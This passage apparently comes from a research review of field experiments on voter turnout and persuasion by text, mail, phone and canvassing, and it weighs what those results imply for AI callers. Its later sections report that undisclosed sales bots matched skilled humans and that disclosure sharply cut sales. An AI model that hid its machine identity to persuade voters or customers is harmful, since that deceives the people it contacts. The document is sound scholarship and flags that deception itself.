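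| Content tested | Gain from this text | Gain from the standard text in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether you vote is public record | 0.50 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| You have the power to influence the election | 0.26 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Get your friends and family to vote | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Set a calendar reminder | No significant gain | 0.10 |
| Names of the candidates for governor | 0.43 | 0.50 |

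Only comparisons within a row are reliable, because the standard text's effect ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 points across experiments. The advantage of mentioning public records disappeared in a Mississippi runoff election. Texts had no effect on people already likely to vote.

Participants' earlier contact with the sender may explain Dale and Strauss's much larger result, but the evidence is inconclusive. Mann (2019), in *Which sms message copy worked best to mobilize subscribers in 2018?*, evaluated texts to 1.8 million people who had previously used the organization's tools and found that turnout rose by only 0.24 points. However, these people had little connection to the organization. Two later trials also found effects below 1 point, with gains of about 0.9 points among young Finns in *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (2024) and 0.3 points in *Examining voting spillover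 effects of text message reminders*. Dale and Strauss were right that an impersonal text can raise turnout, but their estimate of 3 points was probably far too high.

### Conversation or reminder?

The reminder theory explains why a short text from a stranger has any effect, and it fits the evidence on timing and repetition. In 2018, late texts with little more than the time and place to vote raised turnout by 0.41 points. In a runoff in Georgia, one text raised turnout by 0.39 points and two raised it by 0.57. Shaw, Dun and Heise found in *Mobilizing peripheral partisan voters* that texts raised turnout among evangelical Christians in California, and so did any other kind of contact when a late-October text followed it.

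*When does increasing mobilization effort increase turnout* tested whether repeated phone calls work for social reasons or simply as reminders. A second call raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points among people who had answered an earlier one. The researchers thought people might be returning a favor, so some callers offered during the first conversation to call again with a reminder, but the offer did not increase the effect. The second call also worked no better for people who had said they planned to vote, whom a reminder should help most.

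Other results are harder to explain with the reminder theory. The calendar text failed even though it was the purest reminder. The text about public records did better than the standard one, although both gave the same date in the same format.

The phone trials are the most serious difficulty for the idea that contact works because people notice the reminder. People who listen to a hired caller read a script notice the reminder as surely as people who talk with a volunteer, yet volunteers have about three times the effect per conversation in presidential and midterm elections. Those averages come from different campaigns with different lists, so some of the gap may have other causes. But Nickerson's 2002 experiment randomized the calls within one election and also found a large advantage for the more conversational callers, who in that case were the professionals.

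The two explanations are compatible, and the simplest account uses both. If a third of people read a campaign's text, a gain of 0.25 points per person assigned would be 0.75 points per reader, almost exactly what a paid call achieves per conversation in a midterm or presidential election. That may be roughly the effect of a reminder, and a good conversation would add another point or two.

The two explanations lead to very different predictions for an AI caller. If only the reminder matters, a fluent AI call will gain no more than a perfunctory one, perhaps 0.7 points per person reached in a midterm, and a campaign would do better to send texts.

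If the conversation matters, the prediction for AI callers depends on why the good calls worked. If they worked because of their pace and responsiveness, a fluent AI caller should match a volunteer, with an effect of about 2.3 points per person reached in a midterm or presidential election and 3.6 in others. Nickerson's 2002 result favors this explanation, because coached, paid callers were effective without a volunteer's commitment to the cause. But all of those callers were human, and if voters responded to that, an AI caller would match a volunteer only as long as people thought it was a person.

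A campaign could test this cheaply with software. Once someone picks up, the software would randomly either hold a conversation or play a recorded reminder with the same facts. By the earlier shortcut, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 20,000 answered calls. If the campaign randomized before dialing and a third of people answered, it would need a list of about 176,000 people. Adding a group that talks with human callers would show whether the software's conversations are as good as theirs.

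## Why personal contact works

A canvasser's visit may do little by itself to raise turnout. In one trial that Gerber and Green describe, canvassers at the door only asked residents how they intended to vote, and turnout did not rise. The effect of an ordinary visit therefore probably depends on what canvassers ask people to do, or on how people feel about the person asking. Researchers have tested several such explanations separately, often by mail or phone, which lack many other features of a visit.

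### Being seen

*Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (Gerber, Green and Larimer, 2008) reports an experiment in which about 80,000 households were each mailed one of four letters eleven days before Michigan's August 2006 primary, and another 100,000 were mailed nothing. The simplest letter told people to do their civic duty and vote. A second added that researchers were studying who voted. A third listed the past turnout of everyone registered in the household, and a fourth listed the neighbors' turnout as well. The third and fourth letters also promised an update after the election, so recipients knew that their household or their neighbors would learn whether they had voted.

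The gains in the table are per person assigned and come from J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Turnout among people who got no letter was 29.7%.

| Letter | Gain in turnout (points) | Increase over the letter above |
|---|---|---|
| Civic duty | 1.8 | |
| Researchers are studying who votes | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| The household's own voting record | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| The neighbors' records too | 8.1 | 3.2 |

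An impersonal medium thus had a very large effect once it made people accountable to others. J-PAL's description of the neighbors letter as about as effective as canvassing understates the letter's effect, because the New Haven visits raised turnout by about 8 points among people reached but only 2.4 points among everyone assigned a visit. The letter also cost $1.93 per extra vote, compared with about $20 for a typical canvassing campaign.

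The effect is much smaller in a prominent race. Before a high-turnout election for governor in Wisconsin, a neighbors letter raised turnout by 1 percentage point overall and by 3 points among people with about a 30% chance of voting.

People also respond to what their voting record shows. In another mail experiment that J-PAL summarizes, letters showing people an election they had missed produced 28% more votes than no letter, while letters showing one they had voted in produced 18% more. If people had reacted only to being watched, the two letters should have worked equally well.

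Thank-you letters complicate this account. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos mailed people thanks for having voted in the past, and turnout rose by about 2.4 points in each of three elections. In one of them, Georgia's 2010 primary, a version that thanked people just for paying attention to politics, without mentioning their voting record, did about as well. A friendly letter may therefore add 2 or 3 points without the threat of exposure, though Gerber and Green think the finding needs more research.

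Many households that got the neighbors letter called the number printed on it and asked to be left off future mailing lists. Researchers have since looked for gentler versions.

The Michigan letters show that accountability can raise turnout without any human contact, but not that canvassers raise turnout this way. Canvassers don't usually mention the neighbors' voting records. At most, the voter may feel that somebody now expects them to vote and might ask about it later.

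### Being asked by a person

Many people find it unpleasant to refuse someone face to face. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) measured how hard people try to avoid it. In 2008 they sent fundraisers for two charities to 7,668 households near Chicago. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on their doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to check if the household didn't want to be disturbed. A warning should make people who enjoy giving more likely to be at home, and people who give because they hate refusing less likely.

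Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut that share by 9%, and the flyer with the box cut it by 23%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, but the flyer with the box cut the share of households that gave by 28% for a local children's hospital and by 40% for an out-of-state charity. Almost all the lost donations were of $10 or less. People who wanted to give but disliked the interruption could have donated by mail or online, but only one household did. DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that saying no to the fundraiser was as unpleasant as losing $3.80 for the hospital and $1.40 for the other charity. In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), they conjecture that similar pressure operates in phone drives but less in mail appeals.

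A donor can end the discomfort immediately by giving a few dollars, but a voter who says yes to a canvasser has to act days later, when the canvasser is gone. The pressure has to last until then, and it may do so because people expect someone to ask whether they voted.

In *Voting to Tell Others* (2016), DellaVigna, List and colleagues studied this expectation. In 2011 they asked people in the Chicago suburbs to take a short survey, knowing from public records who had voted in 2010. When a flyer announced that the survey would be about voting, participation fell by 20% among nonvoters and did not rise among voters. Shame at not having voted therefore seems to matter more than pride in having voted.

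A second part of the experiment avoids the problem that nonvoters might dislike talking about politics. The researchers offered half the respondents $5, or a survey eight minutes shorter, if they said they had not voted. About half of nonvoters lied without this incentive, and the share fell by 12 percentage points with it. The offer rewarded voters for lying, but their lying rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. Most voters gave up the time or money rather than deny that they had voted.

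The researchers used these choices to put a price on the motive. Someone who hasn't voted can either admit it or lie, and will choose whichever is less unpleasant. For a person who would be ashamed to admit it,

value of voting "to tell others" = number of times asked × the smaller of (shame of admitting it, discomfort of lying).

DellaVigna and colleagues estimated the shame of admitting to not voting and the discomfort of lying about it at about $7 each, on average. People reported that others had asked them about five times, and being asked added about $15 to the value of voting, or $3 per question. The value per question is less than $7 because people who would feel little shame admit that they didn't vote, while those who would feel a lot lie, at a cost of only $7. DellaVigna and colleagues calculated that turnout would fall by 2 points if nobody ever asked.

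Expecting one more question from a stranger should have a much smaller effect. Their model predicts that announcing a visit to ask about voting would raise turnout by 0.3 percentage points. When they announced such visits with flyers just before two elections, turnout rose by 1.3 points in 2010 and 0.1 in 2012, but neither increase was clearly different from zero. In a larger trial that Gerber and Green describe, telling people in a mailing that they might get a call about their experience at the polls raised turnout by a quarter of a point. A visit raises turnout by 3 points or more per person reached, so expecting a stranger's question can explain only about a tenth of that effect.

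People might instead feel obliged to the particular person who asked, but there is little evidence for this. Asking for a promise to vote made no difference in West Haven and no clear difference in New Haven. In 2008, callers raised turnout by phoning back people who had said they planned to vote and asking whether they could still be counted on. The same approach failed in another large experiment in 2010.

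### Knowing or resembling the person who asks

People probably feel more obliged to a friend than to a stranger. In *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting*, Schein, Vafa and colleagues studied Outvote, an app whose users texted their own contacts before the 2018 midterm. Users chose which contacts to text, and the app skipped each one with a probability of 5%. The skipped contacts became the control group.

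Many users gave up partway through a long list, and some went back and texted people the app had skipped. As a result, 29% of the people assigned a text got one, and so did 13% of the control group. Schein and colleagues therefore focused on 27,464 people who were among the first 103 on a user's list and could be reliably matched to voting records. Turnout was 78.9% among those assigned a text and 75.9% among those assigned to be skipped. Adjusting for past voting and other traits reduced the 3-point gap to 2.1 points, or 8.3 points per person reached.

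The 95% interval around that estimate is wide, from 1.2 to 15.3 points, mainly because the control group had only 1,454 people. Even 1.2 points would be nearly four times the effect of a delivered mass text. The wording is unlikely to explain the difference, since about 98% of the messages were the app's default texts or minor variations on them. The most common one gave the election date and a link for finding a polling place, much as a mass text would, but it came from someone the recipient knew.

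It is unclear why it mattered that the text came from a friend. Schein and colleagues suggest that the appeal was more personal, that people respond more to a sender they know, or that they didn't want to disappoint a friend, but they did not test these explanations separately. People may also be more likely to read a text from a friend, which would explain part of the effect.

Neighbors are weaker ties than friends, but contact from them can still raise turnout. Before Virginia's 2017 state elections, 1,009 volunteers each signed up to contact at least three likely Democrats who were not expected to vote. In *The Effectiveness of a Neighbor-to-Neighbor Get-Out-the-Vote Program*, Handan-Nader, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired voters who lived close together and randomly chose one of each pair for a volunteer to contact. Volunteers working in their own district lived about a third of a mile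 from their voters on average. They raised turnout by 2.3 percentage points among the voters assigned to them, a large effect given that 31% of these volunteers never opened their assignments. Volunteers from outside the district had no measurable effect.

However, the comparison between locals and outsiders was not randomized. The outsiders contacted different kinds of voters, used different methods and were more likely to drop out, and 44% of them never opened their assignments. Handan-Nader and colleagues also cite Betsy Sinclair, Margaret McConnell and Melissa Michelson, who found that canvassers seem to be more effective with voters from their own zip code. The two results agree, but local volunteers may also differ from outsiders in commitment or knowledge of the area.

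The evidence on resemblance between canvasser and voter is weaker still. In 2001, Latino canvassers worked in a largely Latino farming community in California. The turnout figures in Gerber and Green's review imply a gain of about 6 percentage points for each Latino voter reached and 3 for each non-Latino voter, but the trial was far too small to tell those two effects apart.

### Making a plan

Many people who intend to vote never get around to it, and a conversation might help them work out when and how they will go. Nickerson and Rogers (2010), in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, tested this by phone before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers from a professional firm used one of three scripts. The standard script reminded people of the election and their duty to vote. The second also asked whether they intended to vote. The third added questions about when they would go to the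 polls, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions, and think tying an action to a particular time and place makes people more likely to follow through.

The experiment covered 287,228 people, and the firm was assigned to call about 58,000 of them. The table gives effects in percentage points per person reached, with standard errors in parentheses.

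| Script | All households | One eligible voter | Two or three eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.2 (1.5) | −0.7 (2.1) | 0.3 (2.1) |
| Plus "do you intend to vote?" | 2.0 (1.5) | 1.1 (2.1) | 3.0 (2.1) |
| Plus three planning questions | 4.1 (1.7) | 9.1 (2.3) | −1.5 (2.4) |

With all households combined, the planning script worked, but the experiment was too imprecise to show how much the planning questions added to the question about intentions. The result was clearer in households with one eligible voter, where the planning script did 8 points better than the question about intentions alone, while in larger households it had no effect.

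Nickerson and Rogers had not expected this difference. They suggest that people who live with other voters already discuss when to go to the polls, so the planning questions are redundant. People in one-voter households were more likely to answer those questions with "don't know," which supports this explanation. The explanation is sensible, but an unexpected effect in one subgroup needs a second trial.

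Later trials have not been encouraging. Gerber and Green report that a planning call slightly lowered turnout in a study by Dustin Cho, and that a mailing with planning prompts raised turnout by 0.5 points, although it also thanked people for voting. *Implementation Intentions, Information, and Voter Turnout*, published later in *Political Psychology*, describes the original finding as "largely unreplicated."

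The effect of the planning questions also seems to depend on who asks them. In 2010 Mann and Klofstad had four phone banks each call more than 100,000 people with the same chatty script, which included planning questions. Two of the firms specialized in political or fundraising calls and raised turnout by 0.9 and 1.4 points per person reached. The other two took all kinds of work, pushed through calls mechanically and raised it by only 0.2 points. If the script alone were enough, all four should have done about equally well. People may need time to think about their answers, which a hurried caller doesn't give them.

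### How the effect spreads at home

*Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson 2008) reports a trial in which canvassers visited two-voter households in Denver and Minneapolis before the 2002 primaries. They urged half of the people who answered the door to vote and the other half to recycle. Turnout was 56.3% in the first group and 47.7% in the second, a gap of 8.6 points. About 60% of the effect, or roughly 5 points, passed to the other voter in the household. Only 562 people answered the door, so both estimates of the effect are rough.

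The first voter may have voted out of obligation to the canvasser. The second voter never met the canvasser and had promised nothing, so only something that happened at home, such as a conversation or the offer of a ride, could have led them to vote.

The result also counts against planning as the main reason visits work. Nickerson and Rogers found that planning questions had no effect in households with two or three voters, yet these visits had a large effect in two-voter households. The two trials took place in different elections, and one was small, but if people in such households already make plans without help, planning is unlikely to explain the visits' effect.

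Impersonal messages may spread in much the same way. Researchers texted 250,000 Swedes before the 2019 European Parliament election. Turnout rose by 0.3 percentage points among the recipients and by about half as much among the people they lived with, though the second increase could be chance. It did not rise among their colleagues. Texts sent at midday lowered turnout among housemates who were unlikely to vote. The researchers speculate that some recipients voted early and alone instead of taking their families along on election day.

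### What each explanation predicts for AI

The evidence for accountability is the strongest, because the Michigan researchers increased the pressure step by step in a very large sample and later trials confirmed the basic pattern. The evidence for planning comes mostly from one subgroup in one trial. Friends and neighbors clearly can raise turnout, but none of these trials randomly assigned similar voters to hear from either a friend or a stranger. The evidence for obligation to the asker comes mainly from donations, where people can comply immediately.

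None of these experiments varied one ingredient of a doorstep visit while keeping the rest the same, so they show what can raise turnout but not how much each ingredient contributes to the 3 to 4.6 points that a visit adds. Several ingredients probably work at once.

The explanations nevertheless make different predictions about AI, especially about what happens when people know that they are talking to software.

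| If contact works through | A conversation with AI should | If people know it is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to a reminder | Do as well as any reminder people notice | Little changes |
| Making a plan | Match a good human caller, mostly among people who live without other voters | Little changes |
| Accountability to household or neighbors | Do no better than a letter with the same information | Little changes |
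| Obligation to the person asking | Match a human only when people take it for one | Most of the effect disappears |
| Acquaintance with the asker | Add little, however fluent it is | Little changes, unless it was posing as a friend |

Planning is the most favorable case for AI. Software can ask the three questions, wait for an answer, look up when the polls open and suggest another time if someone has to work late. It also has no quota of calls, so it could avoid the hurried delivery that may have made the script less effective at the cheaper phone banks. But if the Pennsylvania result was a fluke, these advantages may matter little.

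If accountability is the main reason personal contact works, AI has little to add. For decades, anyone with a voter file has been able to print people's voting records in a letter. The pressure comes from the household or the neighbors, so it doesn't depend on whether the sender is human. Campaigns have held back because the strongest letters make people angry, and a chatbot that brought up someone's missed elections could easily do the same.

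Obligation is the hardest part of personal contact for software to reproduce honestly, since people may feel less bound by a promise to a machine. An unknown chatbot can't draw on acquaintance, but AI can write messages for people to send to their friends. Outvote's users almost always used ready-made texts, and about 5,000 of them sent 132,000 messages. Its reach was limited by how many people were willing to text their friends, and better writing would not change that number much.

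A campaign could test the role of obligation without deceiving anyone. It would tell everyone at the start that they were talking to AI. At the end, it would tell a random half that a named volunteer would read their answer and check in with them after the election. Both groups would have had the same reminder and help with planning, so any difference in turnout would be due to the volunteer expecting one group to vote.

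## What canvassing does to opinions and vote choice

Nearly everyone agrees that people should vote, so a canvasser who encourages voting can appeal to a social norm. There is no such norm about whom to vote for, and many Americans consider that choice private. Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, use this difference to explain why the methods that raise turnout may fail to change votes. If they are right, social pressure does little to persuade voters, and AI's inability to exert it would matter less for persuasion than for turnout. But canvassing may also have less effect on vote choice for AI to reproduce.

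### The 49 experiments

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 existing field experiments on persuasion and added nine original studies. In the existing studies, campaign contact within two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one vote changed for every 800 people.

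That average is weak evidence about conversations because it combines visits and calls with mail and advertising, and one very precise mail experiment accounts for about 70% of the weight. The eight existing studies of personal contact averaged −2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, which is too imprecise to be much use.

Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, a national canvassing organization, mostly during the 2016 campaign. The organization first recruited voters by mail for a series of online surveys on many subjects. Its canvassers then visited these people and talked about either the candidates or something unrelated. Only people who answered the door got the follow-up surveys, so comparing the two groups gives the effect per person reached.

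In the four experiments that measured support within two months of the election, the visits had an estimated effect of about −0.25 points, with a standard error of 1 point. Combining all the new studies from those two months with older studies of personal contact gives an average effect of 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66). Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain such a small effect, because the same organization raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina that year.

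Even a small persuasive effect can matter, because converting an opponent's voter changes the margin as much as mobilizing two supporters. With an effect of 0.58 points, 100 conversations would improve a candidate's margin by about 1.2 votes. If the canvassers instead raised turnout by 3 points in a group where 80% favored the candidate, the margin would improve by 1.8 votes. Mobilization is the better choice on these figures, as Kalla and Broockman also conclude. But the question isn't settled, because persuasion would gain 3.3 votes at the top of the interval.

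Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters can rely on the party label. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have also heard the main arguments from the media and remember the ones they care about. Earlier visits from other campaigns are an unlikely explanation, because most voters in these studies had received no other persuasive visit, and campaigns change votes in some elections that are just as competitive.

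### When campaigns do change votes

Those elections have no party label to guide people. In ballot measure votes, campaign contact changed people's choices by an average of 3.2 percentage points (1.4 to 5.0), although many of those experiments tested mail. In primaries, the average was 4.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. The best single result for canvassing comes from Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where Working America's visits raised support for its candidate by about 11 points a week later. In the last week of the campaign, the estimate was still 9 points but was by then too imprecise to rule out zero.

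Contact long before a general election can also seem to work. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that measured support soon after early contact and again later. In three of them, the campaign also tried the same kind of contact close to the election. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
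|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television ads, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Visits, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Visits, Washington State special election, 2015 | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

None of the later effects is statistically significant. Some of the decline may be a statistical artifact, because all four studies began with a high estimate, and estimates that are high partly by luck tend to fall when researchers measure again. In Ohio, the August visits that seemed to help the Senate candidate had no measurable effect on support for the presidential candidate, and visits in early June had not helped the Senate candidate either. Still, a survey taken a few days after a summer conversation is poor evidence about votes in November.

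The last exception is unusually careful targeting. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent mail about the Republican incumbent's record only to those who shared its view. Support shifted by 3.9 points. In 2016, Working America used early experiments to find out which voters responded to its visits, then concentrated on those voters in Ohio, where its visits gained 2.75 points in the presidential race. According to a brief from the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), such targeting gained 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state. But the Ohio result comes from a comparison over time, not a randomized trial, and Kalla and Broockman caution that all these successes could be flukes. Few campaigns could afford the preliminary surveys and experiments, and most voters don't answer surveys.

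### A campaign that may have backfired

In October 2008, a liberal organization tried to win votes for Barack Obama in Wisconsin, a swing state. It randomly assigned 56,000 people, each the only registered voter at their address, to receive visits, phone calls, mail, a combination of these, or nothing. Canvassers asked each person which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred. If the person didn't already feel strongly about either candidate, the canvasser then delivered a ten-sentence message criticizing John McCain's economic policies and praising Obama's.

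Bailey and colleagues estimated that assigning people to receive a visit lowered support for Obama among them by 1.6 to 1.9 points. The decline was statistically significant in some analyses but not others. All the analyses ruled out a gain of more than half a point.

The canvassers reached only 20% of their list, so the effect per person reached could be a loss of almost 10 points. The leaflets they left where nobody was home may account for some of that loss. A loss that large is also inconsistent with the other evidence. Working America used a similar script in 2016 without any clear backlash, and the average effect of personal contact is slightly above zero. The Wisconsin trial is therefore better evidence that the visits didn't help than that such visits usually do harm.

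The trial also shows how surveys can distort the evidence on persuasion. Among people who had not voted in any recent election, those assigned a visit were 3.9 points less likely to answer the follow-up survey. Among survey respondents, the visits appeared to raise turnout by 1.5 points, but official records for all 56,000 people showed no effect. Records can't correct a similar error for vote choice, because the ballot is secret. Recruiting people before the visits, as Working America did, makes such problems easier to detect.

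### A campaign that worked in France

The French Socialists' 2012 campaign changed votes but did not raise turnout. Vincent Pons, who helped direct the campaign, randomly assigned whole precincts to visits and compared their official vote counts. According to J-PAL, the visits raised François Hollande's share of the vote by 3.2 percentage points in the first round of the presidential election and 2.8 in the second. The gains came mainly from right-wing candidates' share of the vote.

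In The Journalist's Resource's *Door-to-door canvassing campaigns can sway voter decisions*, Pons describes multiplying these figures by the share of French doors that volunteers knocked on to get the campaign's national effect. The figures therefore seem to describe what happens when volunteers knock on every door, and are not simple effects per person assigned. The effect per conversation would be larger.

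The result also depends on the 791 of 3,260 territories where volunteers followed the random assignment. J-PAL reports no significant effect across all the territories. This would be expected if volunteers elsewhere chose their own precincts, because the treatment and control groups would then have received similar numbers of visits. But the territories that followed the assignment may also have had better-run campaigns, so the estimate may not apply to the rest of the country.

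In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Winning votes, one conversation at a time* (2018), Pons said that almost all of the effect remained in the parliamentary elections a month later and about half after two years. J-PAL gives much smaller gains for the two rounds of those elections, 0.9 and 0.7 points compared with the earlier 3 points, most likely because the later figures are effects per person assigned to canvassing.

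France may have been unusually favorable ground. Most of the voters had never had a canvasser at the door, and French voters have weaker ties to parties than Americans do. Pons thinks such a novel and well-organized effort made people think better of the candidate. Barton, Castillo and Petrie (2014), in *What Persuades Voters?*, offer a similar explanation for why visits from an American candidate for local office won votes: by spending scarce time on a visit, the candidate gave voters a costly signal of quality. In Italy, too, city council candidates won votes by visiting people, but only from others on their own list, as Cantoni and Pons found in *Do Interactions with Candidates Increase Voter Support and Participation?*

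If visits persuade people because they take effort, a message from software will not have the same effect once people know how little effort it took.

### Deep canvassing

The visits described so far mostly delivered arguments about candidates. Deep canvassing is a longer, nonjudgmental conversation in which the canvasser and the voter exchange personal stories, usually to change attitudes toward a group of people. A typical conversation lasts about ten minutes and goes as follows:

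1. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion on a policy and what considerations they see on each side.
2. The canvasser listens and asks questions without criticizing the answers.
3. The canvasser tells a story about someone the policy affects, which may be the canvasser's own.
4. The voter tells a related story, for example about a time when others judged them for being different.
5. The canvasser helps the voter connect the two experiences, then asks whether the conversation has changed their mind.

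A 2014 study in *Science* reported that a short conversation could durably change opinions on gay marriage. The journal retracted the study the next year, after Broockman and Kalla found problems while trying to repeat it (Retraction Watch, *Science advances incrementally*, 2016).

Broockman and Kalla then ran their own trial in Miami on attitudes toward transgender people. They recruited 1,825 voters by mail for an apparently unrelated series of online surveys and randomly assigned them to a deep canvassing conversation or one about recycling. According to PBS, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters in June 2015.

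The deep canvassing conversations made people about 10 points warmer toward transgender people on a scale from 0 to 100. By comparison, Americans' feelings toward gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect of the conversations lasted at least three months and did not depend on whether the canvasser was transgender.

The evidence that the conversations changed political opinions was weaker. The first two follow-up surveys showed no effect on support for a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the third survey. Support was then 0.36 points higher in the deep canvassing group on a seven-point scale. The difference remained after people saw an attack ad and was 0.30 points after three months, but these last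 two results pass only a more lenient statistical test. They registered the change in wording before the third survey, which makes the result more credible, but they had not planned it from the start.

Larger trials found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. Conversations about unauthorized immigrants reduced exclusionary attitudes (prejudice and opposition to policies that would help the group) by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The other two experiments, on attitudes toward transgender people, found effects of 0.08 standard deviations in one and 0.04 in the other, which used phone conversations.

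On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 0.08 standard deviations equals 4 percentage points. The Miami effect was much larger: a 10-point change on a scale from 0 to 100 is at least 0.2 standard deviations, because the standard deviation on that scale cannot exceed about 50. The later figures are a better guide to what a campaign can expect, because they come from far more conversations and several organizations.

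### Which parts of the conversation matter

The immigration experiment also tested what made the conversations work. Some canvassers only presented arguments, while others presented the same arguments and also exchanged stories with the voter without judging them. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. This suggests that a ten-minute conversation with a person is not persuasive in itself, though it doesn't show that arguments never work.

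The voter's own story may matter less than early accounts of deep canvassing suggested. In one version of the second experiment, canvassers shared other people's stories on video instead of their own, and this also reduced prejudice. Kalla and Broockman conclude that voters don't need to draw an analogy with their own experience. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman 2023) later tested several ways of using stories separately and found support for "perspective-getting," or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

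Listening had seemed just as important, on the theory that people become less defensive when nobody judges them. The immigration experiment could not isolate the effect of listening, because the canvassers who exchanged stories also listened without judging. Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat (2025) tested that effect in video conversations and found that high-quality listening added no persuasion. It might still help canvassers in other ways, such as by keeping people at the door long enough to hear the story.

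These findings are encouraging for automating deep canvassing. Software can tell someone else's story even though it has none of its own, and the phone trial shows that the canvasser doesn't have to be there in person. But human canvassers conveyed all of these stories, and people may respond differently when software does it.

### Separate benchmarks for votes and opinions

The benchmark for an AI system that tries to persuade people depends on what it is trying to change. The table gives approximate effects per person reached.

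| Outcome | Human benchmark | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Vote choice, last two months of an American general election | 0.6 points (−0.5 to 1.7) | Measured near or on election day |
| Vote choice on a ballot measure | 3 points, including mail | Measured near or on election day |
| Attitudes toward a group and related policies, after deep canvassing | 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations (2 to 4 points on an evenly split question) | At least four months in the immigration trial |

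Deep canvassers can shift opinions on immigration by about 4 points, so a chatbot that shifted them by 4 points would only equal a human. It would seem about seven times as persuasive as a canvasser if it were compared with the 0.6-point benchmark for general elections instead. If researchers questioned people only right after the chat, the chatbot might not even equal the deep canvassers, whose effect lasted for months.

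The wrong benchmark can also make AI look less effective than it is. If AI phone calls in late October moved half a percent of voters from one presidential candidate to the other, the effect would be tiny compared with that of deep canvassing, but about as large as the average effect of human callers and canvassers that close to an election.

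## Automated callers and chatbots before large language models

The first field trials that put software in a human caller's role used programs much simpler than today's language models. These programs followed tight scripts and could handle only the kinds of reply their designers had foreseen. One set of trials measured a chatbot's effect on turnout. In the others, software phoned people to sell loans, offer freight orders or collect debts. Those calls weren't political, but they show how people respond when a machine asks them for something.

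### A voting reminder from a chatbot

Resistbot is a political chatbot that turns its users' text messages into faxes to Congress. Before a 2019 election, it reminded users to vote and told them where and when. In *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, Mann (2020) found that these messages raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. Resistbot's own experiments in 2018 had found smaller but statistically significant gains.

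The 2019 gain is about seven times what mass texts achieved in the 2018 midterm, but the chatbot's ability to converse is only one possible reason. The people it messaged had chosen to use Resistbot for political purposes, so they knew the sender and probably cared about politics. Most methods of contact also work better in elections that, like this one, are neither presidential nor midterm. Most importantly, the message was a reminder with some practical facts, which an ordinary text could also have delivered. The result is therefore good evidence that a familiar chatbot can remind people to vote, but only weak evidence that talking with one makes them more likely to vote.

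Resistbot supplied the data and paid Mann less than $2,500 for the analysis, but it had no right to review the article.

### Sales calls with and without disclosure

Software matched skilled human callers in a trial of sales calls. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a highly structured call from either a bot or a human worker. According to *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, Leeuwis's summary for marketers, an internet finance company in Asia was offering loan renewals to reliable borrowers, with a promotion that expired after 24 hours. The company had trained the bot on recordings from its call center, and 97% of customers did not notice they were talking to a machine.

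When the bot did not identify itself, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. According to Leeuwis, the proficient workers were the company's top fifth by past performance, so this was a high standard. But the task was easy for software because the customers had good reason to want the offer and could accept it before the call ended.

When the bot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by 79.7%. More than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure, but that explains only part of the drop. The roughly 44% who stayed on the line produced about 20% of the usual sales, so they bought less than half as often as customers who had not been told the caller was a bot.

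The bot and the offer were the same in both cases, so the drop must come from what customers believed about the caller. Those who knew it was a bot were curt with it and rated it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less badly, so the drop may be smaller now than in 2019.

Waiting until customers had decided before telling them that the caller was a machine reduced sales only slightly. Even leaving aside the deception, this would be less useful to a campaign, because a sale is complete once the customer agrees, while a voter who learns that the caller was a machine can still decide before election day to ignore the request.

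### Freight orders for truck drivers

Disclosure did much less harm in a trial on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of a call from the platform's voice bot. The bot asked whether the driver still drove a certain route and could take a load. In some versions it said at the start that it was an AI, and in some it used interjections such as "well" or fillers such as "um."

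The table shows the percentage-point difference between each version and the plain, undisclosed bot. The figures come from the online appendix by Xu and colleagues.

| Change to the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| Fillers | 7.3 | 19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | 7.3 | 13.3 |
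| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | 1.8 (not significant) | 15.0 |

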